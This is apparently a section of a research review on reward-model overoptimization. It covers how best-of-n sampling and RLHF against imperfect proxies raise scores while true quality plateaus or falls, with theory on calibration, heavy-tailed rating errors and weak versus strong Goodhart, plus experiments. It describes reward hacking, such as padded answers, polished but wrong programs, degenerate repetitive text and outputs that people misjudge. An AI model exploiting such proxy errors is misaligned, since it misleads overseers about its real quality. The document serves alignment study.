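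The argument's weak point is that its main theorem treats the values of different outcomes as statistically independent, so knowing how much people like one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. A person who dislikes one invented citation will probably dislike the next one. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but they still assume the groups are independent of each other. If a few general principles determine most of what people want, far fewer bits might be enough.

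The theorem also concerns systems that fully maximize the proxy. Developers stop training most deployed models early and then run them with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe.

### How far the evidence reaches

The gold model in the 2022 experiment sometimes gave scores that a person would not. With 30,000 draws, the winning answer to the riddle was a pothole, described as a weakness in a road that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge. Extreme outputs can therefore receive wrong scores from the gold model as well as the proxy, so part of the measured curve may reflect the gold model's errors.

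Those mistakes could distort the result in either direction. The gold model may have penalized unusual answers that people would have liked, which would exaggerate the fall. It may also have made the same mistakes as the proxies, which shared its GPT-3 architecture and learned from its labels, and so missed harm that people would notice. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real raters. They also list the narrow setting as a limitation, although they saw visually similar curves with WebGPT. They mostly used default settings for PPO.

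"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" supports a fall in gold score only over the range it measured, which ends at about 10 nats for best-of-n. Its statement that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility "in the limit of optimization" goes beyond this evidence. Both of its formulas continue downward forever because of their algebraic form. A real score can't do that if answers have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many answers, and one of them has the lowest gold score. As n grows without limit, best-of-n sampling returns the answer with the highest proxy score almost every time, so its gold score must eventually level off at that answer's value. That value may be very low, and reaching it may take more draws than anyone could make.

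The models of 2022 are small by 2026 standards, and their coefficients are now of historical interest, but the general pattern has held up better. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Aouad and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found a similar inverted U when they trained models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

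Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n design on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. Their theory explains why quality initially rises with the square root of KL divergence. They fit how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data, but not the shape of the decline after it. They leave tests with human raters to future work.

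The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines judges that write their verdicts as text. It reports that the best gold score in a run was strongly associated with the size of both the judge and the optimized model. But the analysis fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations, and the authors say it does not establish a universal law. They also do not use their fits against KL divergence as quantitative evidence, because they could not fully reconstruct how earlier processing produced the KL values.

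A peak followed by a fall is only one possible result of optimizing an imperfect proxy. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-n and related methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who identify conditions for four different curves. Quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The result depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimization favours.

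## The view that the losses level off

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not have to make quality fall. Past some point, extra optimization may raise the score while adding little or nothing to quality, which wastes effort but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues make the strongest case for this view in work published in September 2026. Their argument builds on a much simpler model of rating noise.

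### Independent noise slows the gain but never reverses it

Suppose a rater scores every output at its true quality plus a random error:

score = quality + error

The error is independent of quality, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. As before, V is the variance of quality and N the variance of the error. The previous section stated that a fraction V/(V + N) of any high score is real, and the derivation is short. Take some number b and look at the remainder, quality − b × score. The covariance of quality with the score is V, because the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of the score is V + N. The covariance of the remainder with the score is therefore V − b(V + N), which is zero when

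b = V/(V + N)

When two quantities are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are also independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score, so the expected quality of an output is b times its score.

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, b is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.18 points, above the mean.

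| n | Expected score | Expected quality | Approval gap | Quality if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The approval gap and the quality of the outputs both increase with n. An operator who trusts the score at n = 1,000 believes the outputs are twice as good as they are, but was still right to draw a thousand instead of a hundred. With this noisy score, it takes a little over forty draws to get the quality that ten draws would give with an error-free score.

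Even a poor rater helps in this model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to connect a reward model's accuracy on test pairs with the share of its score gain that is real. A standard formula for bell curves gives the link:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√b)/π

The rater in the table ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. A rater who ranks only 60% correctly has a b of about 0.1, but the draw that rater scores highest out of a thousand is still one standard deviation better than an average output.

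In the worst case, all the options are equally good and the differences in score are pure luck. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on decision analysis, reports that the chosen option then falls short of its score by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. Even so, choosing by score is no better or worse than choosing at random.

Even without exact bell curves, drawing more outputs cannot lower the expected quality of the one selected, as long as expected quality never falls as the score percentile rises. Gui and colleagues write the expected quality of best-of-n as an average over score percentiles u, weighted by the density n·u^(n−1), and a larger n shifts the weight towards higher percentiles.

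### How preference data limits the gain

The noise model takes the proxy as given. Aouad and colleagues ask how much any proxy can achieve when developers have only M comparisons to build it from. They imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The base model picks a suitable response without any information about quality. An optimized policy also sees the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the base model can average at most K nats. Its gain, the expected quality of its choice minus the average quality of the stock, then satisfies

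gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use everything it could learn from the data. When the logarithm is smaller, the policy can learn nothing more from the comparisons, so moving further cannot raise the limit.

The term in K is the straight line that the 2022 curves followed at first. Selection at K nats is as strong as a filter that accepts one output in e^K. On a bell curve, the share of outputs more than x above the average shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²), and it reaches 1/e^K at x = σ√(2K). The proof also covers every other way of using K nats. Under the base model, the average of exp(t × (quality − average)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t, because the choice is independent of quality. At a distance of K nats, the average of t × (quality − average) is therefore at most t²σ²/2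 + K. Dividing by t gives the inequality from the previous section, whose tightest form is σ√(2K).

Aouad and colleagues derive the term in M by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. Choosing any other response gains nothing on average, because the labels carry no information about it. Even if the comparisons identified the best of the 2pM responses perfectly, the gain would be no more than the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve, which is at most σ√(2 log(2pM)). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response of average quality instead.

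For example, suppose that σ is 1, p is 0.001 and developers have 300,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 600, and its logarithm is about 6.4. For best-of-64 sampling, K is only 3.2 nats, so K sets the limit on the gain, which is 2.52. At about 1,600 draws, K reaches 6.4 nats and the limit reaches 3.58. More draws don't raise the limit further.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. The policy compares every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For large budgets, picking the best suitable response from that ranking gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the limit is at most about √2 times this gain. Random errors in the labels do not change the result much if each response is scored by the share of comparisons it wins, because the errors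 average out as the number of responses grows.

### Why a calibrated proxy cannot be overoptimized

Quality can still fall when it has an upper limit, because a policy can end up anywhere below that limit. Aouad and colleagues avoid the fall by using a proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given all the comparisons. Such a proxy is calibrated, meaning responses with a score of 1.2 have an average quality of 1.2.

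The proof takes one step. The optimized policy chooses on the basis of the comparisons and the prompt, and the proxy already reflects everything these reveal about quality. The choice therefore cannot be systematically worse than its score, and averaged over all choices,

expected quality = expected proxy score

A larger KL budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the highest achievable proxy score never falls as the budget grows. Expected quality equals that score, so it never falls either. Both stop rising once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons.

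Calibration is a stronger condition than lack of bias. The *AISC team report*, from a project on limited optimization, considers a proxy whose error averages zero for every fixed action. Such a proxy still overstates the value of the action it ranks highest, just as the winning bid in an auction tends to be too high. The rater in the first table is unbiased in this sense but not calibrated. Halving every score would calibrate the rater and eliminate the approval gap, but best-of-n would still pick the same outputs.

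Calibration can change which output is chosen when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An ordinary output with a score of 2 and an error variance of 1 then has an expected quality of 1, while an unusual output with a score of 3 and an error variance of 9 has an expected quality of only 0.3. Calibration therefore favours the ordinary output, despite its lower raw score. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler, who proposed this correction for business decisions in 2006. Their method combines each estimate with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule, then ranks the options by the result.

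In principle, calibration could also prevent extremal Goodhart. A calibrated proxy gives a high score to an output far from the familiar range only if there is good evidence that the output deserves it. Without any evidence, the proxy gives the output an average score.

### An experiment with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested whether the best achievable gain grows with √(log M). The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. About a third of the prompts were about programming. The researchers divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs for the gold model to judge, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

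They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they tried many values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted these peaks with several functions of M. For ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with accurate labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation between the peaks (R² = 0.992). The R² was 0.803 for growth in proportion to √M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M.

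The result held when the researchers changed the conditions. With accurate labels, R² stayed between 0.970 and 0.992 for all three proxy sizes. It fell to between 0.947 and 0.963 when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The fits barely changed when they replaced best-of-n with a method that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This method weights each response in proportion to exp(β × proxy score), where a larger β means stronger optimization.

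The experiment clearly rules out fast growth, but it provides much weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M fitted the 0.6-billion-parameter results almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) and a straight line in log M differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Only the larger proxies with accurate labels showed a statistically significant advantage for the square root. The number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons grew, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from more varied prompts.

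The theory suggests a rule for how much optimization a dataset can support. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM). In best-of-n sampling, K also grows with log n, so twice as many comparisons support roughly twice as many draws. But doubling the KL budget requires roughly squaring the number of relevant comparisons. In the example with p = 0.001, moving from 6.4 to 12.8 nats would require about 180 million comparisons instead of 300,000, and it would raise the limit on the gain by only 41%. Doubling the limit would require more than 60 trillion comparisons.

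These numbers matter most for training, which can easily produce a large KL divergence from the original model. The trained model in the answer-length example was 32 nats from the original, so by this rule it would need about 40 trillion comparisons, even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt.

### Does quality hold after the peak?

The experiment does not show that the losses level off, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of each peak in the gold score. A proxy whose gold score peaks at 1 and stays there gives the same data point as one whose score peaks at 1 and then collapses.

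Evidence for a plateau would therefore have to come from the calibrated-proxy argument, but ordinary reward models are poorly calibrated on unusual outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested publicly available reward models on problems with known answers, so it did not rely on a gold model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the responses, and a reward model selected from up to 512 of them, which is about 5.2 nats of selection at most.

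| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. To test this, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses to GSM8K training problems. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted its error from the reward score as a penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. A rough correction for unfamiliarity thus removed most of the decline, which supports both sides of the dispute. Quality can hold up if the proxy discounts what it has no data on, but the reward models did not do this by themselves. The penalty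 was less effective on BBH-Hard, which was not in the network's training data, and accuracy there still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) tries to build the discount into the reward model by estimating how uncertain each score is. In its example of what an uncorrected proxy can reward, an overoptimized model is asked for a company that gives back to the community and ends up repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". A proxy that scored such text at its true expected quality would probably not rank it above a normal answer.

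It is harder to know that such estimates are right. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an essay replying to earlier claims that uncertainty solves the problem, argues that calibration largely deals with regressional Goodhart but not with the extremal kind. People can correct a score they have often seen come out too high, but not scores at extremes they have rarely met. Bayesian methods also usually assume that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. If every hypothesis about what people want is wrong in some unusual region, averaging them does not produce the right score there.

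The essay adds that having a correct hypothesis may not be enough. If it has less than half the weight, an optimizer may choose something terrible under the correct hypothesis because it scores highly under the others. One reply to the essay argues that this is unlikely if the correct hypothesis assigns a very steep loss to giving up anything important, because such a loss counts heavily in the average.

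In the theorem of Aouad and colleagues, a response that appears in no comparison has average expected quality, so choosing it gains nothing. In their experiment, however, every gain came from responses to new prompts, which appeared in no comparison. The reward models achieved these gains by generalizing from similar texts, and the theorem represents this generalization only through p. Generalization also lets a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers keep preferring them past the length where they help. A proxy that did not generalize would be safe from this error, but it would be useless for new prompts.

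The theory also makes failure look mild because of where it starts. The base model's choices have the average quality of the whole stock of answers, so a policy that optimizes pure noise ends up with the same average quality it began with. Marklund and colleagues use a closely related model of selection but get a catastrophic outcome, because they start from the present state of the world and assume that it is far better than the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. For language models, the milder assumption is plausible as long as the optimizer chooses among the base model's own answers. It is much less plausible once training can produce any text, since most possible texts are gibberish.

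Even a plateau in this experiment would have been in the gold model's score, not in quality as people experience it. On the four prompts that the researchers checked, the gold scores were not quite bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the low side, though √(log M) still fit well. A more serious concern is that the noisy labels contained only random mistakes, which average out as comparisons accumulate. If all raters prefer an answer with an invented source, more comparisons strengthen that preference in the reward model. A perfectly calibrated proxy trained on such ratings would give the expected approval of each answer, so the proof would guarantee only that approval, rather than quality, does not fall.

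## How the shape of rating errors decides the outcome

Whether quality falls after its peak or levels off depends on the errors in the highest scores, so it matters how common very large errors are and which outputs receive them. Strong selection may work well with one rater and fail with another whose errors have the same average size.

### Errors unrelated to quality

The previous section's noise model, in which more selection always helps, assumes that quality and rating error are independent and both follow bell curves. A bell curve is light-tailed, meaning that very large values are far rarer than in a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law.

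Suppose an output scores 10 points above average. That could be 5 points of quality plus 5 points of error, or 10 points of error alone. If quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely, because one value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. If the probability of a value x instead shrinks as exp(−√x), which is heavy-tailed, error alone is 3.7 times as likely as the even split. For an output that scores 100 points above average, error alone is 63 times as likely.

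With heavy tails, an extreme score comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, the cause is nearly always error, and the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to the average for all outputs as the required score rises. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential curve and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs instead grows without limit.

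When rating errors are independent of output quality, choosing outputs by their ratings may be no better than picking one at random, but on average it can't be worse. A better output needs less upward error to exceed any given score, so the outputs that exceed it are at least as good on average as the whole population.

This result concerns regressional Goodhart, not extremal Goodhart, because the errors have the same distribution for every output, so the rater judges unfamiliar outputs as well as familiar ones. The reassuring half of the result also depends heavily on the errors being independent of quality. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2. An output that scores 10 then has an expected quality of 2. Now suppose the rater becomes perfectly accurate on outputs with a quality above 1 or below −1, and makes the same errors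 as before on the rest. An output that scores 10 is then almost certainly mediocre with a large error, and its expected quality is about 0.56. However high the score, the expected quality can never exceed 1. Strong selection therefore gives worse results even though the rater has become more accurate.

### Average quality at each score percentile

Gui and colleagues start from a curve that covers every kind of error. Let Q(u) be the average quality of outputs at score percentile u. They call this the calibration curve. With the percentile density from the section on sampling, the expected quality of the output that best-of-n selects is

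V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

One more draw changes the result only if it beats the best of the first n. For any percentile u, the probability that the first n draws all land below u and the next one lands above it is u^n(1 − u). The gain from the extra draw adds up all the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by this probability:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n(1 − u) dQ(u)

The weights are never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues also prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start.

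The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the 101st draw depends mainly on how Q changes near the 99th percentile. This gives a rough way to predict where V peaks. In the answer-length example, quality starts to fall at 300 words, which is the 97.7th percentile of the base model's answers. The weight is largest at that percentile when n = 0.977/0.023, or about 43 draws, which is not far from V's actual peak between 30 and 40.

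With the calibrated proxy of Aouad and colleagues, outputs with higher scores are better on average, so Q never falls as the score rises. Their guarantee against a downturn and Gao and colleagues' falling curves therefore come from different shapes of Q at the highest scores.

### Four kinds of error

The shape of Q depends on the kind of error. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. To score 4, a right answer needs an error of 3 and a wrong answer needs an error of 4. The probability that an answer with this score is right depends on how likely the error of 4 is compared with the error of 3. The table gives that probability for four kinds of error. The first three have a scale of 1 for all answers. The last has a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones.

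| Score | Gaussian (bell curve) | Laplace (exponential tails) | Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom (power-law tails) | Gaussian, wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 37% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | almost 0 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% | almost 0 |

When rating errors follow a bell curve, each extra point makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the point before, so higher scores are increasingly strong evidence that an answer is right. With Laplace errors, the factor is always the same, about 2.7 here, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence. With power-law tails, an error of 20 is hardly rarer than an error of 19, so a very high score provides almost no evidence about whether the answer is right.

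Gui and colleagues prove the general version for quality that has an upper and a lower limit. With independent Gaussian error, best-of-n keeps improving towards the best possible quality, but very slowly. If quality varies continuously, halving the remaining shortfall eventually requires raising n to roughly its fourth power. With Laplace error, quality levels off between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed error, expected quality eventually returns to the average of a single draw, so if selection helps at any n, quality must peak and then fall.

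They also simulated these cases with up to 512 draws. For power-law errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), quality rose and then fell at every correlation between score and quality that they tried. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 to 32 draws and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30, on a quality scale from −1.73 to 1.73. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

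### Why errors on bad outputs matter most

In the last column of the table, the errors are light-tailed and average zero for right and wrong answers alike, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to wrong answers. The reason is visible in the formula for a bell curve. The log probability of a score s for an output of quality r is roughly

−(s − r)²/2σ²

where σ is the spread of errors on outputs of that quality. Expanding the square gives a term −s²/2σ² and a term sr/σ². For large s the first term dominates, and it depends only on the spread. An extreme score therefore points to the outputs that the rater judges least consistently, whatever their quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if the spread is largest at one particular level of quality, best-of-n converges to exactly that level. When that level is the worst one, strong selection ends up far below a single random draw.

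Their simulations confirmed this. When errors were widest on the worst outputs and the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, quality peaked at 4 draws and had fallen by 1.94 points at 512 draws. Since no output can have a quality above 1.73, the selected outputs were by then worse than average. At a correlation of 0.8, quality peaked at 32 draws, and at 0.9 and above it did not decline within 512 draws.

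Of the four cases, the one that comes closest to extremal Goodhart is the rater who is reliable on ordinary outputs but erratic on strange, bad ones. In the other three cases, the rater is equally reliable on all outputs. The erratic rater will look accurate in almost any test on ordinary outputs, but strong selection will then find the strange, bad outputs that scored high by chance.

The match is imperfect because errors outside the familiar range may be systematic rather than random. In the answer-length example, raters consistently overrate padding, so quality falls even without random error. The calibration curve describes such cases too, but Q describes outputs of the unchanged model, so it can't predict what happens once training produces outputs that this model would almost never write.

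Checking the average rating error at every level of quality could still miss the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outputs. If quality has no lower limit, selecting for higher and higher scores then drives expected quality down without limit.

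### Competition between right and wrong answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores follow bell curves, these two maxima grow roughly as

best correct score ≈ μc + σc√(2 log n)
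best incorrect score ≈ μw + σw√(2 log n)

Here μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are the standard deviations of those scores. The averages determine whether correct or wrong answers win when there are few draws, and the standard deviations determine it when there are many. This gives four possible outcomes.

| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
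|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls |

In the second row, the wrong answers catch up when the two maxima are equal, which happens near

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the spreads differ by 0.3, the crossover n* is about 259. If the spreads differ by 0.2, n* is about 268,000, more than four times the largest sampling run of Gao and colleagues. This 0.1 change multiplies n* by about a thousand, so an estimate of n* from a small sample may be far off.

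The crossover n* can be far above the number of draws that gives the highest accuracy, so an operator who treats it as the limit may draw too many. Yano and colleagues describe it as a rough scale, although it matched the best n well in their simulations. Suppose the spread is 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, and half of all answers are correct. Accuracy calculated from the full distributions peaks at about 71% near 15 draws. It falls to about 64% by n* = 259 and returns to 50% only after more than 3,000 draws.

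To see whether real scores fit this picture, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score an existing collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with the model that answered it. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. The scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, though less often under one of the reward models. The conditions for a rise and fall are common in these data, at least if bell curves describe the scores well. The analysis covers only problems with checkable answers, and the researchers leave open-ended tasks to future work.

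### Evidence from reward models in use

Gui and colleagues measured the top of the calibration curve directly, using public data on 13 reward models and five tasks. The tasks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Four language models from 2024 had written 32 answers to each prompt between them, and an automatic check had marked each answer right or wrong. For each of the 65 pairings of task and reward model, they compared the accuracy of the four answers the reward model scored highest with that of all 32.

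In 59 pairings, the top four were at least as accurate as average. They were less accurate in the other six, all of which involved the programming task MBPP+. The clearest rise and fall came with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, where accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 0.059 at n = 32 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.100).

With three other reward models, even choosing the higher-scoring of two programs lowered accuracy. With 32 programs to choose from, accuracy fell by 0.171 for InternLM2-7B, 0.165 for Starling-7B and 0.076 for Nemotron-340B. The losses for the remaining two were smaller and less certain.

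Wrong programs with high scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid code, to define the requested function and to describe what it does. This fits the idea that superficial signs of quality dominate the highest scores, but it is only a correlation. As a test, the researchers included a crude score that rewards only length, and it had a bad top tail on all five tasks.

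Whether a reward model failed also depended on which language model wrote the answers. The four programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest were 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but about 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. A number of samples that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and task.

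These failures are weak evidence for extremal Goodhart in particular. All six reward models ranked programs poorly overall, telling right programs from wrong ones with 39% to 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Overall ranking accuracy predicted which pairings would fail almost as well as the measurement on the highest-scored programs did. None of the 65 pairings clearly shows the more worrying pattern, in which a proxy is good overall but bad among the outputs it scores highest. That pattern has so far appeared mainly in simulations.

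A separate experiment comes closer to that pattern. Gui and colleagues had one model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, then scored them with several reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, there was no statistically clear fall in accuracy. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answer, placed where the user's question normally goes, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and fell by 0.06 by 256. There was no clear fall when the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder. The unfamiliar format may have done more harm than the missing information, as one would expect if reward models fail on inputs unlike their training data.

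Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted failure, so the shape of the scores alone could not have identified the bad pairings. Very high scores can come from excellent answers or from rating errors, and the only way to distinguish the two is to check the answers themselves.

### Why a finite test cannot rule out a later fall

All 59 of the better results apply only up to 32 draws. Suppose two proxies have the same calibration curve except in the top fraction δ of scores. Best-of-n gives a different result for the two only if at least one draw lands in that fraction, so

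difference in V(n) ≤ R·(1 − (1 − δ)^n)

where R is the distance between the worst and best possible quality. If the difference is confined to the top 1 in 100,000 scores, it can change the expected quality at 32 draws by at most 0.03% of the whole scale. Testing on more prompts would not raise that limit.

Gui and colleagues conclude that testing up to a given number of draws, n, cannot show that quality will keep rising beyond it. Their example is a rater whose errors follow a bell curve except in a tiny share of cases, where they are heavy-tailed. However small that share is, expected quality eventually returns to the average as n grows. Halving the share only doubles the number of draws it takes for the flaw to show.

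The same inequality means that a plateau or decline in a test doesn't rule out a later recovery, because Q could rise again beyond the tested range. Predicting either a rise or a fall beyond that range therefore requires an assumption about the errors. Gui and colleagues and Yano and colleagues both use their theories to derive rules for when to stop sampling.

### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

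*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sorts these outcomes into three regimes, according to what happens among outputs that score above a high threshold as that threshold rises.

| Regime | Correlation between score and quality among top outputs | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | May fade | Keeps improving |
| Weak | Falls to zero | Stops improving |
| Strong | Becomes negative | Falls |

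El-Mhamdi and Hoang introduced the distinction between weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. In their simplest weak case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rating error follows an exponential distribution. If the average error is 0.1, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero among the top 10% of scores, and selecting more strictly within that group leaves expected quality at 0.90. If the average error is 1, expected quality levels off at 0.58.

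They also estimate how selective one can safely be. If score and quality have an overall correlation of 0.99 and the error follows a bell curve, the score stays informative until one selects roughly the top 1 in 50 billion. If the error follows a power law instead, the limit under their rule of thumb is the top 14%. The overall correlation is the same in both cases, so reporting it alone would not distinguish them.

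*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) introduces the benign regime by dropping the assumption that errors are independent of quality. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality has the larger variance, expected quality keeps growing in proportion to the score, even though the correlation between quality and score fades to zero among the highest scores.

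Their other example shows that the outcome depends on how errors relate to quality, as well as on how heavy the tail is. Low-quality outputs tend to receive larger errors, and the errors follow a power law. Selecting for high scores then drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the required score divides expected quality by about 4 when the tail exponent is 3, and by about 16 when it is 5. If the errors were independent of quality, a lighter tail would have reduced the damage. They also cite a proof that a penalty on KL divergence does not prevent failure from heavy-tailed errors.

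Papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for quality that falls to its minimum, so a return to average quality under independent heavy-tailed error is weak by their definition. It is strong by the definition in the table because quality falls from its peak.

Maier and colleagues argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Human preferences involve many things that a proxy leaves out, and errors can grow along any of them. Their claim about the default goes beyond the evidence, since the theorems cover only particular distributions and most of the 65 pairings showed no failure within the range tested. Their claim about the breaking point is better supported, at least for more draws than anyone has tested.

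If someone can measure quality, they can find the point within the tested range where further optimization starts to lower it. Gui and colleagues could tell that quality peaked at two draws for Eurus-RM-7B because an automatic check had marked every program right or wrong. For an essay or personal advice, the only available measure is often another person's approval.

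## Whether people's own judgement fails, or only the model trained on it

Most of the curves in the earlier sections were measured with a gold reward model or an automatic check instead of human raters, so they cannot show how far people's approval can be trusted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work. Even if everyone agreed on the shape of the curves, they could still dispute whether heavy optimization produces outputs that people themselves misjudge or only misleads the model that predicts their ratings.

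### Two errors with different symptoms

On a common scale, the approval gap is the sum of two differences:

proxy − quality = (proxy − approval) + (approval − quality)

Reward-model error is the difference between the reward model's score for an output and the rating people would give it. Rater error is the difference between that rating and the output's actual quality. If an operator has people rate every output and optimizes those ratings directly, only rater error remains.

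Errors in the reward model and errors in human judgement look different once people examine the optimized outputs. If only the reward model is wrong, people dislike the outputs it scores highly, so their approval falls while the model's score keeps rising. If people are wrong too, their approval rises with the score even though quality does not. Using a larger reward model or collecting more comparisons can reduce only the reward model's error.

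Measuring both errors requires a proxy score, a human rating and an independent check of quality for the same outputs. Measuring how the errors grow requires all three at several optimization strengths.

### Summaries that people rejected

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early OpenAI experiment in which people judged outputs at several optimization strengths. The researchers used RLHF to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They optimized the models with PPO and a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

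To find out how far they could optimize against an early version of the reward model, the researchers trained a range of policies with penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the original posters' own summaries. Under light optimization, the labellers liked the policies' summaries better than before. Under stronger optimization, their actual preference dropped below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a gold model in place of people, so their substitute reproduced at least this kind of failure.

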